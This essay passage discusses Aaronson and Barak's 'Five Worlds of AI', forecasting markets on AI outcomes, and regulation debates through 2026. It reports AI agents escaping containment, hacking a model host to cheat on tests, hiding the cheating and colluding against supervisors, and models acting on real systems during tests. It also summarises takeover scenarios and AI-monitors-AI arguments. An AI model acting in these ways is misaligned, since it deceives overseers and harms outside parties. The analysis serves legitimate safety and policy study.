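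In December, Aaronson joked that he had used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology" to choose his probability. He took the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane, about 50%, and what all his other friends might, about 0.1%, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. The result is about 2.2%. More seriously, he wondered whether he should admit that he had never been a forecaster and keep refusing to make predictions, instead of letting people talk him into ones he would later regret.

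Other people's figures vary about as widely as the joke suggests. Aaronson wrote that doomers tend to give between 10% and 95%. He also reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and his former student, had given 20% at a recent panel discussion. A commenter named Christopher, who had understood Christiano's figure to be about 50%, didn't think the difference was large. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so two pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds would raise it to 50%. Ernie Davis, commenting on Aaronson's December post, put the chance that AI would be the primary driver of some apocalyptic scenario within 200 years at less than 1%, though he added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much.

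These people were not all estimating the same thing. "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for such guesses. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it for the probability of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that any empirically minded person ought to be moving toward Yudkowsky's beliefs, and that he was doing so himself. He was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as they were. In the part of their story where an AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth within days, he felt there must be practical bottlenecks they hadn't accounted for. His figure has presumably risen above 2%, but he didn't give a new one. He did give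 a probability on another question in the comments, where he put the chance that Covid came from a laboratory at around 15%.

In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote in 2026 that he didn't know whether this was "literally our last year alive", though he doubted it. He was much surer that it was the last year of mathematics and theoretical computer science research in the style people had known. This bears on one reason he gave in 2023 for keeping AI-Fizzle on the list, which was that AI might never get beyond mixing and matching ideas from the Internet. If that possibility is gone, some of AI-Fizzle's probability has to move to the other worlds, though not necessarily to Paperclipalypse.

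Barak gave no figure. Commenting on Aaronson's March 2023 post, he said he differed from the doomers partly because he didn't believe in AIs that behave perfectly while they wait for the right moment to take over. He wrote that AIs couldn't do anything perfectly, and that more than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition they still mislabeled pictures in embarrassing ways. This is a reason to doubt the canonical version of Paperclipalypse, but not a decisive one, because an AI's deception would only have to be better than people's attempts to detect it.

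### Forecasts of the five worlds

Dan S, who worked with Metaculus, offered in the comments to have a crowd of forecasters estimate the probabilities. Aaronson, Barak and Moshkovitz, or another small group with an odd number of members, would agree to vote, on a set date, for the world they thought had come about, and the forecasters would predict the vote. Barak replied that he had no high hopes for Metaculus's survival if civilization didn't continue in a recognizable form. Aaronson declined too. The plan would have replaced a vague question with a fairly precise one about how a few people would vote, but it could only have worked if those people survived.

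Metaculus opened its question anyway, nine months after the essay. In mid-2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus together gave these probabilities for 2050:

- Futurama: 27.1%
- AI-Dystopia: 24.7%
- Singularia: 20%
- Paperclipalypse: 16.5%
- AI-Fizzle: 11.8%

When 245 forecasters had taken part, Metaculus had Futurama at about 30%, Singularia at 19%, and Paperclipalypse and AI-Fizzle at a combined 26%.

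Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, has two markets on the five worlds, both running until 2150. Traders in the first, which moderators will decide, put Paperclipalypse at 7%. In the second, *Which AI future will we get?*, their estimate has ranged from 9% to 30%.

Most of this disagreement is about a single question. In the flowchart, Singularia and Paperclipalypse are the only scenarios in which civilization doesn't recognizably continue, so the sum of their probabilities is the chance of that happening. Dividing Paperclipalypse's probability by that sum gives the chance of Paperclipalypse if civilization doesn't recognizably continue. On Metaculus, that is 16.5/36.5, or 45%. The table shows the same calculations for each market at several points in its history.

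| Forecast | Paperclipalypse | Singularia | Civilization does not continue | Paperclipalypse, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 230 forecasters | 16.5% | 20% | 36.5% | 45% |
| Manifold, first market, 73 traders | 7% | 43% | 50% | 14% |
| Manifold, first market, 77 traders | 7% | 38% | 45% | 16% |
| Manifold, second market, 44 traders | 22% | 23% | 45% | 49% |
| Manifold, second market, 51 traders | 16% | 33% | 49% | 33% |
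| Manifold, second market, 55 traders | 9% | 34% | 43% | 21% |
| Manifold, second market, 69 traders | 30% | 19% | 49% | 61% |

Across these forecasts, the chance that civilization doesn't continue ranges from 36.5% to 50%. The chance that the AIs then wipe people out ranges from 14% to 61%, a spread that is almost entirely due to one market with a few dozen traders. lewikee and Aaronson were arguing about this second probability. lewikee expected it to be very high without a lot of alignment work. Most of the forecasts are well below that, but the forecasters may expect the work to get done.

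### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

Nobody would be alive to collect on a winning share in Paperclipalypse, unless the moderators of the first market counted some lesser disaster as "similar" to extinction. A trader who wanted only profit would therefore sell such shares at any price above zero. Metaculus awards points instead of mana, but it creates the same incentive. A forecaster who cared only about points would put nothing on Paperclipalypse and spread its 16.5% over the other worlds, which would raise Singularia from 20% to 24%. Forecasters who respond to this incentive will understate the risk. The last column of the table is distorted most, because it compares a world in which nobody gets paid with one in which people live in abundance.

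On Manifold, the long wait also keeps traders from correcting a bad price. When Paperclipalypse trades at 30%, someone who is certain it won't happen can pay 70 mana now and receive 100 in 2150, a return of about 0.3% a year. According to the first market's description, its date is too late for profit-seeking bets. When somebody asked why anyone would bet, another trader cited the belief that "the perceived probability will increase in the future". Someone who buys for that reason is predicting other traders' estimates and doesn't need an opinion about AI.

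Prices in small markets are also easy to move. One trader bet 2,000 mana in the first market, which is twice what Manifold gives new users for free and about a fifth of that market's total trading. The second market had 117 traders by June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of its creator's markets, so its price may well have moved again.

The different end dates make the figures harder to compare, but they can't explain why the first market is at 7% and Metaculus is at 16.5%. The market's end date is 2150 and Metaculus's is 2050, and the chance of extinction by the later date must be at least as high. The market also uses a looser definition, which should raise its figure further. The gap must therefore be due to who takes part and what they gain by it.

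Even a patient trader would have to guess how the question will be settled, because the boundaries between the worlds are vague. The second market's creator plans to round the outcome to the closest world or split the payout among several, using the market's own prices as a guide unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. Traders are therefore partly betting on the future price, and the creator concedes that the market is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". One trader joked that in an AI-Dystopia the market "will be forced to resolve as singularia", which, if true, would make some of the money on Singularia a bet on AI-Dystopia.

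## Warning signs and regulation

Aaronson and Barak thought that hardly any regulation would help in Paperclipalypse. They explain why in one paragraph near the end of "Five Worlds of AI". In steps, the argument is:

1. In the near future, almost anyone with a few billion dollars will be able to build an AI capable of recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds better AI in turn), and it might become a superintelligence that destroys the world.
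2. Unlike the builders of a nuclear weapon, they won't need exotic materials.
3. No smaller disaster will come first and raise the alarm.
4. Therefore only a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by military power, might prevent extinction. Ordinary regulations would delay it by a few years at most.
5. Therefore people might want to focus on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely they think Paperclipalypse is.

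The argument depends on the premise about warnings, which comes from the canonical version of a sudden takeover a few lines earlier. A disaster that killed a few thousand people might frighten governments into a halt they would otherwise never accept. Yudkowsky was already calling for such a halt in 2023, which Aaronson and Barak mention without endorsing.

### Rules for the other worlds

In AI-Fizzle, regulation doesn't matter much. In Singularia, it would be unnecessary unless governments wanted to speed up AI's arrival. In Futurama, regulators would try to ensure that AI does more good than harm and that the world doesn't slide into AI-Dystopia. To prevent that slide, Aaronson and Barak want antitrust law and open science, so that a few companies or governments don't hold all the power. They would use regulation more to democratize AI than to restrict it.

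They would still keep some restrictions. AI might have to go through trials before mass deployment, as drugs do, and developers might delay some releases, as people delay publishing security exploits. But they would put less effort into keeping AI away from criminals and hostile states than into thwarting them, for example by using AI to protect computers from AI-aided hackers. They take cryptography as their model, since most academic experts in that field think restricting ordinary citizens' access would do more harm than good.

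### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument rests on a sensible idea. A farmer choosing a crop can ignore a flood that would destroy every crop equally, even a likely one, but only if the farmer can do nothing about the flood and the choice of crop doesn't make it more likely. Readers of the essay challenged both assumptions.

A commenter named Bruno objected that "gaining a few years is a gigantic win". He compared it to telling a terminally ill patient that they have a few extra years, and added that children would have time to enjoy their childhood. A three-year delay would give eight billion people a total of 24 billion more years of life, equal to 300 million lives of 80 years each. If researchers used the delay to learn how to control AI, it might prevent the extinction altogether.

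A problem can be very hard to solve and still deserve a high priority, because priority should depend on how much a given effort changes the outcome. If the risk of extinction is 2%, as Aaronson estimated in 2023, reducing it by a tenth would save 16 million lives in expectation. Aaronson and Barak could answer that ordinary rules wouldn't reduce it by that much, or at all. But they derive this from their first two premises, and anyone who is unsure about those should give ordinary rules some chance of working. Their argument also covers only regulation, so it gives no reason to neglect technical research on alignment, such as Aaronson's work at OpenAI.

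It is doubtful that the first two premises are both true. Few people can spend a few billion dollars, and anyone who spends that much on computing needs many specialized chips, which are hard to hide. A commenter named dualmindblade wanted governments to monitor large clusters of chips to enforce a worldwide pause, but didn't expect this to happen.

Rules that bind only the leading companies may gain less time than Aaronson and Barak expected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

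Jisk made the more damaging objection, that the rules meant for Futurama would be "catastrophic" in a world headed for Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Jisk argued that antitrust law and open science would keep several companies or governments in a close race. Each would push its AI forward to get an edge, so the first system to reach any new level of ability would be one with the fewest safety checks. If this is right, anyone choosing rules for the other worlds has to consider Paperclipalypse too, because those rules affect how likely it is.

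Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI's future can justify "literally opposite regulatory prescriptions", and gave openness as the main example. Since the experts disagree about which worlds are plausible, he wanted governments to regulate slowly and cautiously, and he didn't yet feel ready to advocate any particular regime. This is understandable, but it isn't neutral, because slow regulation would let a race between AI companies continue, and Jisk thought Microsoft and Google were already in one.

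Jisk concludes that regulators must do the opposite of antitrust and open science "at all costs". This goes too far, because openness would not speed up a race if development were paused. dualmindblade's plan combined a pause with full transparency and the public release of all intellectual property, which would address both dangers.

Barak doubted that such considerations would decide policy. He expected politicians to speed up AI where it made the economy more competitive and to stop it where it threatened jobs or entrenched interests. Concerns about discrimination and disinformation would come second, and all others "a distant third".

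### The warnings of 2026

In the 2023 comments, Aaronson said he would much rather the world saw clear examples of what can go wrong while the stakes were small. His example was Sydney, the Bing persona, which did essentially no harm, and he believed Microsoft had learned a hard lesson from it. David Manheim, another commenter, was not convinced, because Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, had also gone wrong, and the company had then boasted of a testing process that should have prevented a repeat.

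Much more serious examples came in 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. Separately, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

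In his September 2026 blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other skeptics had thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson wrote that these signs had now appeared, and that he was only applying the skeptics' own test. He conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes.

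The premise that AI would give no warning looks wrong for AI in general, but it could still be right for the AI that matters most. In the canonical story, that AI behaves well until it can win, whereas the agents caught in 2026 were not waiting for anything. In August, Aaronson took some comfort that AIs were "merely" breaking out to cheat on tests, not to pursue strange goals of their own, and that nobody had died. These failures show that AIs can get out of control, but a more patient AI might still not reveal its intentions.

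People can also overlook a warning. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search missed and staff found only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four are weaker evidence of misalignment than the UK case, because Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

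Some people did act on the warnings. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming them. The 2023 argument left out this kind of response, though making one institute's tests safer is far easier than stopping a worldwide race.

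### Barak's case for gradual trouble

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Barak supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused it. His answers include misalignment, misuse, a concentration of power among a few people, and a global shift toward authoritarian countries.

Barak argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment". A model given task X might misunderstand it, follow the letter of the instructions but not the spirit, or be so eager to finish that it ignores limits the user obviously wanted. These failures are still related to X, and models generally don't pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal, Z. Barak doesn't think this is just because they can't plan. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted a conjecture in geometry with reasoning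 that ran to more than 45,000 words even in summary.

If misalignment is bounded, people can use AI to monitor AI, because a model doing a task and a model checking it won't collude to pursue a shared goal. Adding monitors therefore helps. For example, if each monitor misses 20% of failures, independently of the others, three monitors would all miss the same failure only 0.8% of the time. Adding monitors wouldn't reduce missed failures if the monitors colluded.

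The calculation depends on the monitors being independent, but monitors built from the same model may share blind spots even if they don't collude. The OpenAI incident also makes collusion look more likely, which is a problem for Barak's argument. The agents' aim was bounded, to complete their assignment, but they still coordinated to deceive the people in charge. The incident doesn't refute him, because the agents were not monitors with a different task. Barak says that he hasn't defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it is the main kind, and that it may not last as models become more capable.

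Barak compares two stories of how AI might escape control:

- **Sable**, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI manipulates its own training to preserve its desire to take over, then smuggles out copies of itself. It releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.
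- **AI 2027**, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Each AI in a series helps to build and align the next one, and each is more powerful but potentially less trustworthy. Agent 4, already badly misaligned, deceives people and makes sure that Agent 5 is worse.

Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic, because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in believable companies and government agencies. He can't rule it out, but he thinks it has become less likely and should produce warning signs along the way. In 2025, Aaronson found the scenario's timescale aggressive but couldn't rule it out either.

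Barak also treats the series of agents as a continuous process and models their misalignment, m, with a differential equation. In the simplest case, dm/dt = km, so misalignment shrinks toward zero if k is negative and grows exponentially if k is positive. Barak thinks it very unlikely that the rate of change would be exactly zero, and he is optimistic that people can make misalignment shrink with enough investment. But k need not be constant, so misalignment could shrink for years and then start to grow once models can hide it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar possibility among its limitations, that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

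METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

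Unlike Barak, who is reassured by how models behave, Jurkovic and colleagues are reassured by what models can't do. Models' behavior might stay the same as they improve, but these limits will not. The limits on recursive self-improvement may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

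### Barak's "hot mess" and the case for a pause

Barak guesses that if AI goes badly, there will be no single cause. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centers. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models to laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret program, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

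No AI in this story has the goal of harming anyone, so the story isn't an example of Paperclipalypse even if the war kills everybody. It is also a warning about regulation, since the government's restrictions help cause the disaster. Barak worries that measures against one danger can make another worse, and he prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

Barak nevertheless takes a pause more seriously than the 2023 essay did. He thinks the best reason for a pause is that safety research could catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time well, since they reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change. Companies might also race to sell their existing models during a pause, or disguise the training of new ones as ordinary use. Even so, he wants researchers to study verification and thinks a verified pause should be an option.

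### How far politics has moved

Aaronson has also moved toward supporting stronger government action. When Yudkowsky's followers warned him about AI in 2008, he asked what they wanted him to do about it, and he still thinks that was a fair question at the time. He thinks Yudkowsky's warnings may even have sped up AI by drawing the attention of people who later founded or funded AI companies. By 2025, he considered the requests straightforward: more regulation for safety and transparency, and more alignment research. He wrote that governments needed to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should pressure them if they weren't. In February 2026, he invited Soares to speak about the book at the University of Texas, but he gave no opinion on its proposals in his announcement.

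He has been wary of how governments use their power. In June 2026, he wrote that the White House had imposed unenforceable export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, its new flagship model, days after customers started using it. He saw this as punishment for defying the administration, because OpenAI faced no such measures for a model that was probably just as dangerous. If he is right, a government can stop a leading model almost overnight, but its reasons may have little to do with safety.

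In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the closest thing to the halt that Aaronson and Barak thought so drastic. It has not become law. In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cites the OpenAI escape and says the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty".

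*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition is much broader than the usual meaning and might cover models already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Such a ban would directly target the first premise of the 2023 argument.

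The bill falls well short of a militarily enforced worldwide halt. Outside the United States, it relies on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. But it combines two fears that, according to the essay, would lead to opposite rules, since Sanders objects both to machines that nobody can control and to the "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" who own them. Most politicians have been more cautious. On the day of the announcement, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that this act would only have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely.

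Britain has proposed an international agreement, but not a halt. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If an escape like OpenAI's were detected, disclosure would help other countries learn from it.
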